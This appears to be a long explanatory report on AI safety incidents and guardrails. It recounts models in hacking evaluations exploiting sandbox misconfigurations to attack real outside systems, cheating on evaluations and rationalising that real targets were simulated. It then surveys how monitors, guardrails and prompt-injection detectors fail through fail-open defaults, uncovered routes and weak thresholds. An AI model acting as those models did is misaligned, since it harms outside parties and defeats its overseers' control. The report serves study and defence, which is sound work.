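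Anthropic later tested whether monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a publicly available model, would have blocked all three incidents, and the classifiers that check autonomous actions in its coding product would have blocked two. Another type of monitor, which reads the model's written reasoning after a run, missed the Mythos 5 incident, the one that worried Anthropic most. The model's reasoning had led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Anthropic built the live monitors in response to the incidents, so the test probably overstates their effectiveness a little.

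AISI attributes much of the failure to an outdated judgment. It had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it did not revisit this quickly enough as the models improved. There had been warning signs. In April, the AISI blog reported that an agent inside one of the institute's sandboxes had identified the institute by name. On 21 July, four days before the incident began, the blog reported cheating in all of AISI's evaluations of hacking ability. Neither finding involved an attack on outsiders, so the danger looks clearer in hindsight than it was at the time. Still, the cheating was a good reason to check what else the agents could reach.

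Anthropic had made a similar misjudgment. It says that a test containing only fictional companies can seem low-risk because nothing inside it is real. That reasoning leaves out what an agent might do outside the test.

The hardest question is how much the models were to blame. In July, Anthropic said its incidents were closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. By September, Anthropic had changed its view and thought Claude had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing its task. It also regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

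The change of view rests partly on experiments in which Anthropic restarted the models from points in the original transcripts and altered what they saw. Mythos 5 became more willing to admit possible harm when the signs of a real system were clearer, but its behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. Claude Opus 4.7 had correctly recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A third, unreleased model had stopped by itself in the original run, which Anthropic at first found encouraging, but it carried on in most of the repeats.

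AISI's researchers reached similar conclusions about Mythos 5. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July test in simulation and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar problems in models from other developers, but these were especially prominent in Mythos 5.

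Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, is wary of this emphasis. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American, arguing that talk of agents "going rogue" can obscure the human decisions that made the incidents possible. Hobbhahn, by contrast, says that AI companies have an enormous financial incentive to stop their models from behaving like this and still haven't managed to.

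Both have a point, but AISI's figures are hard to explain by human decisions alone. All seven models had open internet access in an evaluation, but only two misused it: Mythos 5 in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. Some of the others may have been less capable, so the comparison isn't a reliable test of good behaviour.

Knowing how far the models were to blame is of limited practical use to evaluators, though. They test a new model because they don't yet know how it will behave, so they can't rely on its good behaviour to keep the test safe. Even in a post about a model's failings, AISI (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

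### What the organisations changed

AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made the three changes it promised in August and could resume most of its evaluations. It had introduced live monitoring, reassessed how it designs tests and tightened controls on internet access, which staff now have to justify for each test instead of granting by default. AISI had also promised extra checks that every task can be solved within the rules.

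Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused its own hacking tests briefly and those of outside partners for longer. It then built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks any action it flags before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched its recent internal tests and found several more sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a compromise of outside systems.

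Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to accept new rules. Partners should:

- run hacking tests without internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation;
- have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox beforehand, under close human supervision;
- confirm that the task has a solution;
- state in the prompt which targets and actions the test allows;
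- run a live monitor that has a copy of those limits, and end any run that breaks them.

The rules also change how evaluators word the limits. A prompt should say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the second sentence becomes false if someone misconfigures the network. At Irregular, that sentence gave Claude a reason to treat real systems as simulated. The experiments with Opus 4.7 suggest that clear limits on authorisation can help, but Mythos 5's persistence suggests that they won't always be enough.

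By September, Anthropic had also added tests for this behaviour to its pre-release checks on new models. One is a misconfigured capture-the-flag exercise that can't be solved within the rules. Anthropic had never before tested models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. It thinks its tests probably have other gaps.

Irregular paused the affected tests, added safeguards and began writing a paper on how to contain such tests safely. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees scope, isolation, monitoring and stopping rules with outside testers. In October, three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends monitoring for unexpected activity, checking that the monitors themselves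 work, and verifying containment before restarting an agent after an incident.

Most of these changes concern containment and monitoring, and the evidence that they work comes mainly from the organisations that made them. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that AI companies locked down their environments quickly after the summer, but that their ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with the models. Anthropic's second search gives this concern some support, since the company had missed the January incident for about seven months.

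Better models may not solve the problem either. In a simulation of a misconfigured test, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. But in September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

METR agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents independently. Under the agreement, METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees can share confidential information with it. The initial term is eight weeks, which the two sides can extend. AISI said in August that it also wanted METR to review AISI's incident, but they had not yet settled the scope.

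## How many AI applications have guardrails, and are they set up correctly?

Most popular open-source AI agents have some kind of guardrail, but few have guardrails that cover everything the agent can do. Outsiders know much less about the closed products that companies build for customers and staff, because they can't read the code. They can learn only a little about these products from download counts for published guardrail libraries.

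### Three designs and where they sit

Suppose an airline runs a chatbot that answers questions and changes bookings. A customer's message goes to the airline's program, which may add text from company documents before sending everything to the model. The model replies with either an answer or a tool call, such as a request to move the customer to another flight. The program runs the tool, passes the result back to the model and eventually shows the customer a reply. The airline can put a guardrail at any of these points.

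Classifier models such as Llama Guard only label text, so the airline's program has to act on the result. The program would run Llama Guard on each customer message before passing it to the chatbot, and on each reply before showing it to the customer. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, lists 13 downloadable classifiers with between 0.5 billion and 20 billion parameters. Nine of them accept only the harm categories their makers chose. Mozilla.ai, which makes software for comparing guardrails, reports in *Introducing any-guardrail* that one of the biggest complaints about these models is that they perform poorly in a company's own setting, partly because the categories don't fit. An airline, for example, may worry less about questions on weapons than about a chatbot that promises refunds the airline doesn't offer.

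OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard classifies text using a policy that the developer writes in ordinary language. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation for *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the policy becomes the model's instructions. The model reasons about the text and ends its answer with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". The airline could therefore ban promises of refunds directly, but a vague policy would probably produce unreliable verdicts.

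Rule and dialogue systems control the conversation as a whole. The best known is NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, which sits between the application and the model and runs checks called rails. NVIDIA describes five types:

- Input rails check or change the user's message.
- Retrieval rails check documents before they reach the model.
- Dialog rails steer the conversation along paths that the developer has written in a special language, Colang.
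- Execution rails check what goes into a tool and what comes out.
- Output rails check or change the reply.

With a dialog rail, the airline could make the chatbot ask for a booking reference before discussing any change. The other rails can call almost any kind of check. NVIDIA's *Overview* mentions pattern matching, safety classifiers, outside services and the developer's own code.

Output validators, the third design, test whether a reply has a particular property. A developer using the Guardrails AI library might add one validator to detect personal data and another to detect competitors' names. The developer also chooses what the program does when a reply fails. According to Guardrails AI, it can return nothing, raise an error, correct the text, ask the model to try again, or return the text unchanged and record the failure. The library can also check users' messages. NVIDIA documents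 how to run Guardrails AI validators inside NeMo's rails, so one application can combine all three designs.

These tools were developed for chatbots, and judging text is different from judging an action. Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, points out that Llama Guard's verdict on a command to delete every file depends on the surrounding words, even though the important fact is that the deletion cannot be undone. Yang was presenting a rival tool, but the objection is sound. Agents therefore usually have other controls, such as a sandbox, a step where a person must confirm an action, or a permission rule that limits which actions the program accepts.

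### Controls in 157 open-source agents

Dai and colleagues counted such controls in 157 agent projects on GitHub. They searched for phrases such as "AI agent" and "browser agent", added projects from curated lists, and kept those with at least 100 stars in May 2026. Each project also had to connect to a model, contain something a user could run, and let the model take actions such as editing files. Nearly half of the 157 were coding assistants or other software engineering agents.

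Reviewers read each project's documentation, code, settings and tests, and recorded what the agent could do and which controls its developers had added. They had to cite a file in the project for every label. The researchers used language models to help find and summarise the relevant files, then checked the results by hand.

| What the agent can do | Projects | Control | Share of those projects with it |
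|---|---|---|---|
| Run privileged commands | 148 | Approval or authorisation | 92.6% |
| Run privileged commands | 148 | Sandboxing | 69.6% |
| Reach files | 153 | Sandboxing | 69.9% |
| Reach passwords and keys | 155 | Hiding or managing secrets | 63.9% |
| Use plugins | 144 | An explicit register of plugins | 72.9% |
| Use a web browser | 119 | Limits on sites and browser data | 73.1% |

Of the 148 projects whose agents can run privileged commands, 45 had no visible sandbox and 11 had no visible approval control. So at least 92 (62%) had both safeguards visible.

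The approval figure is less reassuring than it looks because it includes any explicit grant of access. A project can qualify by requiring a login on part of its interface, even if nobody confirms individual commands. A project also counts if it protects one of the agent's routes to a power but leaves another open, and 152 of the 157 projects gave the agent several routes to similar powers.

Testing was weaker, with adversarial or prompt-injection tests in only eight of the 157 projects (5.1%). Ordinary software tests appeared in 87.3% and tests related to safety or security in 60.5%. Prompt injection means planting text in a web page or file so that the model follows it as an instruction. In 45 projects, the reviewers found a way for such outside text to influence a later action, and all but one of these projects (97.8%) lacked tests for it.

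The study recorded what developers had put in their files, not whether it worked. A sandbox setting counted even if it contained a mistake, and the study could miss controls supplied by a hosting company. The categories changed during the review, and the researchers didn't measure how often two reviewers agreed. Closed business systems may also be better protected than popular open-source projects, because a bank has more to lose than a hobbyist, or worse protected, because public code gets more outside scrutiny.

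The researchers also did not count how many projects used NeMo Guardrails, Guardrails AI or Llama Guard. Most of the controls they describe are part of the projects' own code. Approval prompts can therefore be common even if very few projects use the free libraries.

### Present but incomplete

A stricter study, *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), looked at whether the checks in agents were adequate. It examined 496 places where the code of 40 popular agents calls a language model and uses the reply. Some of the agents, such as Google's Gemini CLI, also appear in Dai and colleagues' study.

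Missing checks are hard to notice by reading code, so the researchers had one AI agent describe what each call was supposed to achieve, without mentioning the checks around it. A second agent, which never saw the code, used the description to list the conditions the call needed to meet. A third listed the checks in the code, and a fourth compared the two lists. Three of the researchers reviewed the results, making 17,428 judgments in total.

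For 82% of the calls, the program ran checks both before and after the model replied. Only 5.3% of the calls met every condition on the list, and the typical call met a third of them. Programs often checked the form of a reply but not its meaning. For example, a program might confirm that it could read the name of the tool the model had chosen, but not that it had offered the model that tool.

The 5.3% figure exaggerates the danger, because a call that meets three of its four conditions still counts as a failure. The conditions also cover ordinary quality problems, such as an empty summary. The researchers traced the consequences of 1,697 gaps and ruled out 83% as threats, often because the gap changed nothing important or another check stopped the bad value. The remaining gaps included 114 where the missing condition would have blocked or limited an attack or a harmful error. Many of these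 shared a cause, so the researchers grouped them into 60 faults. In tests, 38 of the faults caused the predicted problem.

The 38 faults are more worrying. They were in 19 of the 40 agents, and some occurred without an attacker. JARVIS, an agent that chooses among other AI models, picked a tool outside its permitted list in all five runs because its underlying model invented a name that happened to match one elsewhere in the catalogue. Small code changes stopped the original problem in all 38 cases, but only 23 closed the gap completely.

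Another 22 faults never caused a problem, but in 15 cases this was because the model refused the request or a safety layer at the company hosting it blocked the request. A developer who switches to a model that refuses less often could therefore make the application unsafe without changing any of its code.

Weng and colleagues also help explain how approval prompts can be so common and still leave much of what models do unsupervised. Nearly half of the model outputs they traced could determine what the program did next or run as code. In 73% of those cases, only the program or another model used the output, so no person saw it first. A project can require approval for shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and still let the model make many other decisions alone.

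### Uptake of the free libraries

pepy.tech's *nemoguardrails* showed 5.3 million downloads of NVIDIA's library by late November 2026, including about 479,000 in the latest 30 days. Around 1.5 million came in the latest quarter, so downloads have risen well above their earlier average. Automated builds account for an unknown share of that.

depscope's *nemoguardrails* gives an older figure of about 65,000 downloads a week. depscope also reports about 54,000 a week for Guardrails AI, so the two libraries seem to be of similar size. Meta's LlamaFirewall, a set of security scanners for chatbots and agents, is much smaller, with 6,256 downloads in a month according to PyPI Stats' *llamafirewall*. These snapshots may come from different months, but timing is unlikely to explain a gap of more than forty times.

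Inspect, the evaluation harness, had nearly eight times as many monthly downloads as NeMo that autumn. That doesn't show that more people test models than guard them, because a company might download a guardrail once, when it builds its chatbot, and then use that copy to check millions of messages.

Package downloads also miss some of the main ways companies get guardrails. Developers usually download Llama Guard as a model file, which PyPI doesn't count. NVIDIA distributes a version of NeMo Guardrails as a ready-to-run container for business systems. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* says the library comes with OpenShift AI, the company's platform for running models, at no extra charge, so many businesses may have NeMo available without choosing it.

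NVIDIA may soon have better evidence. Its library now sends the company data on how many rails each running copy has, which built-in checks are active and whether it runs as a server. NVIDIA says it will share adoption trends. The data could show how many running copies check tool calls as well as chat, which would be a closer measure of coverage than any download count. It would still be hard to work out how many organisations those copies represent, because each copy gets a new random identifier whenever it restarts, and users can turn the reporting off, which cautious firms seem especially likely to do.

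The share of all AI applications that use a published guardrail library remains unknown. The AI Alliance's survey and the interviews that Deng and colleagues reviewed don't establish it either.

### An uncovered route

An agent can have a working approval step and still delete files without approval. In an invented example, a small firm uses an agent to organise its invoices. The program displays each shell command the model proposes and waits for an employee to click "approve". Later, somebody installs a file-management plugin so that the agent can rename documents more easily. The plugin can also delete them, and it runs with the same permissions as the employee but without the approval step.

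The employee asks the agent to "clear out the old invoices", meaning move them to the archive, but the model takes this to mean delete them. If it proposes a shell command, the employee sees the word "delete" and refuses. If it uses the plugin, the files are deleted immediately, because the approval step is part of the shell tool, which the plugin bypasses.

The approval prompt in this example works, so it would pass a test, and a survey of the code would correctly record that the project has approval controls. A sandbox around the shell wouldn't help if the plugin runs outside it.

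Dai and colleagues recommend attaching controls to whatever needs protection, in this case the invoices, so that any request to delete one would need approval, whichever tool made it. An approval prompt added only to the current plugin would not cover another plugin installed later. They also recommend a test for each powerful route that fails if someone removes the control. The firm could go further and run both tools in a sandbox that contains only a copy of the invoices.

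Weng and colleagues found checks that covered the main path but not others in 28 of the 40 agents they studied. In gpt-researcher, which writes research reports, developers had fixed a security problem by adding a filter that removes code a web browser might run. They added it to two parts of the program that display the model's text but missed the chat panel, which displays the same kind of text. When the chat panel was tested, the browser ran unwanted code in all five attempts.

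### A check on only part of the conversation

Some applications pass a task through several agents. One might greet the customer, a second look up the account and a third issue a refund. AppSec Santa, a site that reviews security tools, explains that in OpenAI's software for building agents, input guardrails run only for the first agent and output guardrails only for the last. If the second agent reads a document containing a planted instruction, neither type of guardrail checks it. However, a guardrail attached to a tool runs each time any agent calls that tool, so a developer can check refunds by attaching one to the refund tool.

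Saving a message before checking it can cause a similar problem within a single chat. Language models usually receive the whole conversation again each time the user writes. OpenAI's *Quickstart*, a guide to the company's free Guardrails library, warns developers to add a message to the saved conversation only after it has passed the check. Otherwise, the guardrail appears to have worked because the user sees a refusal, but the program sends the harmful message to the model with every later turn.

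OpenAI's library also lets the developer choose when a check runs. Input checks run at the same time as the model call, which saves time, while "preflight" checks finish before the call starts. A filter meant to stop customers' personal details from leaving the company has to run in preflight, because an input check may find the details only after the model provider has received them.

A system that checks every message can still miss a danger that develops over several steps. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) notes that NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI typically apply rules to individual inputs and outputs, not to long sequences of actions. An agent's job may include reading a file of passwords or sending data to a website, but doing the first and then the second may be theft. Yang's AgentTrust looks for seven dangerous sequences of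 this kind, but it can recognise only patterns that someone has already described.

### A default left off

Unless the developer chooses another action, a Guardrails AI validator that finds a problem uses the default setting, "noop", which records the failure and returns the text unchanged. An example in Guardrails AI's *Use on_fail actions* checks a sentence containing a person's name and email address. The validator correctly reports a failure, but the name and email address remain in the text and the sample program prints "guarded just fine".

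Such a setting is useful to a company that wants to run a new filter silently for a few weeks to see how many harmless messages it would have blocked. But a developer who never looks at the results gets no protection.

Defaults also differ between products that look alike. OpenAI's *Tripwires* says that the company's Guardrails library blocks by default when it finds a violation. The security company Mend publishes a library with almost identical documentation, but Mend's *Enforcement* says that this library returns the result by default and blocks only if the developer changes a setting. A programmer who moves from OpenAI's library to Mend's could easily assume that blocking is still on.

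NeMo Guardrails can be inactive in a more basic way, because it simply forwards requests to the model if its settings contain no rails. The application still loads the library and sends all its traffic through it, so someone inspecting it quickly could think the guardrail is active.

Changing the default isn't always enough, because the program must also enforce the guardrail's decision. Skyvern, an agent that operates web browsers, has a policy engine that decides whether to permit each action. In Weng and colleagues' test, the engine denied a forbidden click in all five runs, but the code that performs clicks never checked that decision. The model attempted the click in four runs, and nothing stopped it. In the fifth, the model itself flagged the link as suspicious.

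### A wrong threshold

Many classifiers produce a score, and the developer sets the threshold at which the program blocks something. If a message scores 0.7 for threats, a threshold of 0.5 blocks it and one of 0.9 lets it through. A low threshold catches more harmful messages but also blocks more harmless ones, so one that suits a children's homework helper may block too much of a crime novelist's work. A developer who copies a threshold from a tutorial may not find out that it is wrong until users complain, and users who wanted a harmful answer and got it won't complain.

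Even when a classifier gives only a verdict, the application needs a rule for turning it into a decision. STORM, a system that researches and writes articles, asks a model to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether a user's topic is appropriate. Weng and colleagues found that the code treats any answer that doesn't begin with "No" as approval, including "no" in lower case or a refusal to discuss the topic. The code does reject the topic if the request to the model crashes, so its developers apparently planned for a crash but not for the more ordinary case of an answer in the wrong format.

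Accepting only an exact "Yes" would be safer, but it would also reject a harmless topic whenever the model wrote "Yes, that's fine". The program could ask the model again before rejecting the topic.

### A filter that lets everything through when it fails

A guardrail can crash, time out or return something unreadable, and the developer has to decide what the application does next. By default, if a guardrail can't run, OpenAI's library lets the application continue and reports that the guardrail found no violation. A brief network fault would leave a few messages unchecked, but if somebody mistyped the name of the model the guardrail uses, the guardrail wouldn't run until somebody noticed the mistake. Developers can change one setting to make the program raise an error instead.

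OpenAI and Yang use "fail-safe" for nearly opposite behaviours. OpenAI calls its default "Fail-Safe Mode" and the stricter alternative "Fail-Secure Mode". Yang uses the term to mean that AgentTrust sends the action to a person for review whenever the checker breaks.

Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, had a more complex version of the fault. Users can switch on a checker that asks a model whether a proposed action complies with a security policy. Weng and colleagues found that the checker permitted the action if the model's reply was empty or unreadable, or if the request failed. Five of the six paths through the code permitted the action. Two later safeguards would have blocked the action after an error, but the checker returned an ordinary approval instead of an error, so they weren't triggered. The fault mainly affected users who had chosen this extra protection.

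Developers have a reason to let actions through when a guardrail's verdict is unreadable. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) compares several protections for agents, including DRIFT, in which a model decides whether to permit each tool call. The researchers set DRIFT to allow any call when they couldn't read its verdict, to avoid "catastrophic over-blocking". If a checker often produces badly formatted answers, blocking those calls could make the agent useless, and its owner might remove the checker.

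The choice should depend on what the action can do. Letting a museum chatbot answer a question about opening hours without a check carries little risk, but an agent that is about to delete a database should wait. Human review is a reasonable compromise for irreversible actions, but if the checker fails when nobody is on duty, sending an action for review blocks it until someone arrives.

### A self-hosted model without protection

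A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers becomes responsible for protecting it. A commercial provider may check requests on its servers, but a downloaded model has no outside filter until someone adds one.

Where the company adds the filter affects whether users can bypass it. OpenAI's guide shows how to use its Guardrails library with Ollama, a program for running models locally. The guardrail is in the application that sends requests, not in the model server. This is sensible on a developer's laptop, because the server address in the guide's example works only from the same computer. If someone later opens the server to the office network or the internet, anyone who can connect to it can bypass the application and its guardrail.

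The company can avoid this by running NeMo Guardrails as a separate server. Applications send their requests to the guardrail server, which forwards the permitted ones to the model. This works only if the network blocks direct connections to the model. The guardrail server also needs a login, or strangers can still use the model at the company's expense.

The consequences are worse if the exposed system is an agent with tools. Dai and colleagues describe this risk in hexstrike-ai, a project that connects language models to security-testing software. Part of its interface required no login and could be used to run commands on the host computer, and the reviewers found no sandbox. They list this as needing review, not as a confirmed vulnerability. The danger depends on who can reach the interface, and the setup may be harmless on an isolated test machine.

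A feature can also become unsafe when a private tool gains more users. Khoj is a personal assistant that people can host themselves. It has an optional feature that fetches web pages directly, including pages that only computers inside the network should be able to see. A developer wrote in a note that this feature should stay off unless the system has a single user. But once an administrator turns it on, it works for every account. Weng and colleagues used an ordinary account to fetch an internal page during a normal chat.

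## How well do guardrails detect harmful content and actions?

A correctly configured guardrail still has to distinguish harmful messages from harmless ones. Recall is the share of harmful cases it flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

Imagine a filter with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate. It checks a million messages, of which 0.1% are harmful.

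| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless messages | 19,980 | 979,020 | 999,000 |

The filter raises 20,880 alerts, of which only 900 are correct, so its precision is 4.3%. Reading every alert would take 348 hours at one minute each. Blocking the flagged messages automatically would avoid this work, but it would block 22 harmless messages for every harmful one.

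If p is the share of messages that are harmful, then

precision = (p × recall) / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false positive rate).

When p is tiny, precision depends much more on the false positive rate than on recall. Perfect recall would raise precision only to 4.8%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) points out that false alarms also reduce trust in a system, so staff may ignore real ones.

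The same filter would have 98% precision on a test set in which half the messages were harmful. Many papers report a single score, F1, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. This filter's F1 would be 0.94 on the balanced test set and 0.08 on the million messages.

IBM's OneShield, a set of detectors for risky text, shows the same effect with real data. DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *OneShield*, tested its self-harm detector on a prepared dataset and on material that volunteers had submitted to an open-source project. On the prepared dataset, the detector had a false positive rate of 2% and a precision of 96%. On the volunteers' material, its false positive rate was only 0.2–0.3%, but its precision was 30–38% because hardly any of the material concerned self-harm. It missed no real cases, but the percentages are consistent with as few as three cases in one part of the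 data and eight in another, so its perfect recall is weak evidence that it rarely misses cases.

### Independent tests of free guardrails

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten free guardrail models on 1,445 prompts, 935 of them harmful. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B classified 85.3% of the prompts correctly, compared with 82.8% for WildGuard, from the research institute Allen AI, and 81.0% for IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3. The worst model scored 38.0%, barely above the 35% that a filter would get by letting everything through. The Llama Guard models classified 97–99% of the harmless prompts correctly but caught only 4.5% to 21.8% of the harmful ones.

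Most of the prompts came from public datasets, but 145 were new. Qwen3Guard's accuracy was 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones. Young suspects that guardrails do well on public prompts partly because developers trained them on the same material. But the 57-point drop probably overstates the effect of familiar training data, because all but ten of the new prompts were harmful, whereas the public ones included hundreds of harmless prompts. A filter that let every prompt through, and so had memorised nothing, would still drop from roughly 40% accuracy to 7%. Qwen3Guard nevertheless did badly on the new prompts, catching at most 36% of the harmful ones.

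Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre built a broader benchmark, GuardBench, from 40 datasets in five languages. According to IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, its Granite Guardian models took six of the top ten places. IBM had a reason to publicise this, but it didn't design the test, and Young also found a Granite Guardian model in the top three.

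Mozilla.ai tested ten free detectors of prompt injection in *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* One test used 11,250 emails with planted instructions, and the other used 22,550 tables with planted instructions. Both used the same 11,248 harmless prompts. The table shows five of the detectors. Mozilla.ai published precision and recall but not false positive rates, so the rates in the last column are calculated from its figures.

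| Detector | Attacks caught in emails | Attacks caught in tables | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 96% | 94% | about 26% |
| Deepset | 100% | 100% | about 56% |
| Sentinel | 82% | 2% | about 6% |
| Harm Guard | 46% | 9% | about 1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 58% | 4% | about 25% |

PIGuard flags a quarter of harmless prompts, so Mozilla.ai's conclusion that it performed admirably and was permissive enough to let them through seems too generous. If one email in a thousand contained a planted instruction, fewer than one in 250 of PIGuard's alerts would be right. ProtectAI v2 did worse than chance on tables, flagging harmless prompts about six times as often as attacks.

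The harmless prompts came from a separate dataset and weren't ordinary emails or tables, so the false positive rates could be quite different in an office inbox. Mozilla.ai also notes that a newer version of Sentinel came out after the test.

### Developers' own tests

Developers who test their own guardrail choose the data, the settings and the competing models. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba reports that its model ranked first on 8 of 14 public English benchmarks. This is compatible with Young's results, in which Qwen3Guard also ranked first until Young separated out the new prompts.

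*Iris Content Guard* (2026) makes a more useful comparison than most, although it also comes from a guardrail's developers. They adjusted each model's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless items, then measured recall. Their guardrail caught 78.6% of harmful requests. A DeepSeek model caught only 46.6%, although its F1 on requests was nearly the same (88.5%, against 88.8%), so F1 alone would not have shown the difference. Even a 5% limit is loose for a busy product, since it would allow nearly 50,000 false alerts in the million-message example.

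A low false positive rate can also mislead, because a scanner that rarely flags anything will raise few false alarms. *SkillGate* (2026) presents a scanner for malicious "skill files", which tell coding agents how to do particular jobs. It reports that its scanner flagged 1.1% of 1,500 harmless files, while two simpler scanners flagged 50.4% and 17.4%. Adding a language model to one of the simpler scanners cut its false positive rate to 0.7%, but that version flagged only 38 files in total, including harmful ones.

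### Other languages

Developers train guardrails mostly on English, and the guardrails often score lower in other languages. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which introduces a competing product, compares free guardrails on a multilingual set of prompts. WildGuard's F1 was 93.9 in English and 17.3 in Arabic, while Qwen3Guard-8B's fell only from 91.5 to 88.2. Llama Guard 3 scored low in both languages, with 50.0 in English and 46.6 in Arabic. In *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test with African languages and local policies, every family of models scored highest in English.

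In *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, Mozilla.ai tested how guardrails perform when the policy itself is in another language. Its team wrote 30 questions, in English and Farsi, that asylum seekers or the officials who interview them might ask. Three language models answered them, and three guardrails judged each answer against the English version of a written policy and again against the Farsi version. A researcher fluent in both languages also scored the answers.

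The two versions of the policy had the same meaning, so the scores should have matched. Glider, one of the guardrails, changed its score by at least two points on a five-point scale in 36–53% of cases, depending on which model had written the answers. FlowJudge's scores changed that much in at most 3.3% of cases, but it was too lenient. It gave Mistral Small's Farsi answers an average of about 4.7 out of 5, while the researcher gave them 3.55. Mozilla.ai ran these two guardrails only once because of time and memory limits, so some of Glider's changes may be random variation rather than an effect of language.

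The guardrails also gave fabricated reasons for their verdicts, more often when Farsi was involved. For example, Glider marked down one answer for misdescribing people whose names weren't in it. That explanation wouldn't help a reviewer tell whether anything was wrong with the answer.

### Local rules and facts

The asylum questions also show why a general list of harms isn't enough. Telling a political refugee to contact their embassy looks harmless, but it could expose them to arrest or deportation. Guardrails may also need to enforce legal rules. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tests how well various guardrails catch violations of rules based on the GDPR, the European privacy law. LLM Guard had the highest recall (the share of violations caught) of those compared here, at 74.5%, and Amazon's paid Bedrock guardrail caught 43.6%. Llama Guard 2 caught 64.4% but the newer Llama Guard 4 only 6%, so upgrading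 a guardrail can make it worse for a particular purpose. Recall alone doesn't show which guardrail is best, however, because a filter that flagged every message would score 100%.

Some policies also require facts that a guardrail can't get from the text. A chatbot might give an asylum seeker the wrong deadline for an appeal, and a guardrail with no access to the law couldn't check it. Mozilla.ai found that such guardrails often approved answers anyway. In June 2026, it asked 35 conference participants to compare judges that could search the web with judges that couldn't. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* reports that 90% of the verdicts were the same.

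This is weak evidence against giving guardrails search tools, because GPT-5 Nano, one of the models used as a judge, rarely used them, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched in every run. Searching sometimes helped, as when it exposed a factual error that the judge without tools had missed.

### Long conversations and added documents

Harm can build up over a conversation, as it can over a sequence of actions. For example, a chatbot might reveal several facts about a person that are harmless separately but together identify them. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) tested guardrails on whole conversations. It measured the probability that a guardrail gives a harmful conversation a higher risk score than a harmless one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect guardrail would score 1.

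A small version of Llama Guard 3 scored almost 1 on artificial conversations but only 0.695 on a set with harmful conversations written by people. On the second set, Qwen3Guard scored 0.997 and the researchers' own tool scored 0.919. The harmful and harmless conversations in that set came from different collections, so a guardrail might have scored well partly by recognising each collection's style.

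Mishra and colleagues found a cruder flaw in an existing test. Every conversation labelled harmful had three user messages and every other conversation had one, so a program could have scored perfectly just by counting messages.

A model's own refusals of harmful requests may also become less consistent as a conversation goes on, according to *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), which followed conversations for 101 turns. The paper covered too few kinds of request to show how common this is. Still, a filter that checks each message separately can't detect that someone keeps pursuing the same harmful aim.

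Many chatbots give the model company files or web pages along with the user's question, and these documents can also make guardrails less accurate. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) compares guardrails' verdicts on users' messages with and without such documents. Adding documents changed 10.9% of verdicts on average, and about 72% of the changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable, changing 24% of its verdicts. A developer who tests a guardrail only on questions without documents could therefore get a misleadingly good result.

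### Actions whose danger isn't in the text

Guardrails made for text also struggle to detect harmful actions, as Yang's example of a command to delete every file showed. Some newer guardrails reason about each action in more detail, but *ToolSafe* (2026) argues that doing this at every step is too slow to be practical.

In its agent test, Mozilla.ai had FlowJudge and Glider judge whether each of 13,054 tool calls was relevant, complete and on the agent's list of tools. Glider's recall was 32%. FlowJudge's was 4%, rising to 52% when its instructions included examples. The test measures correctness more than harm, but a guardrail that can't identify whether a call matches the user's request is unlikely to detect a dangerous mismatch.

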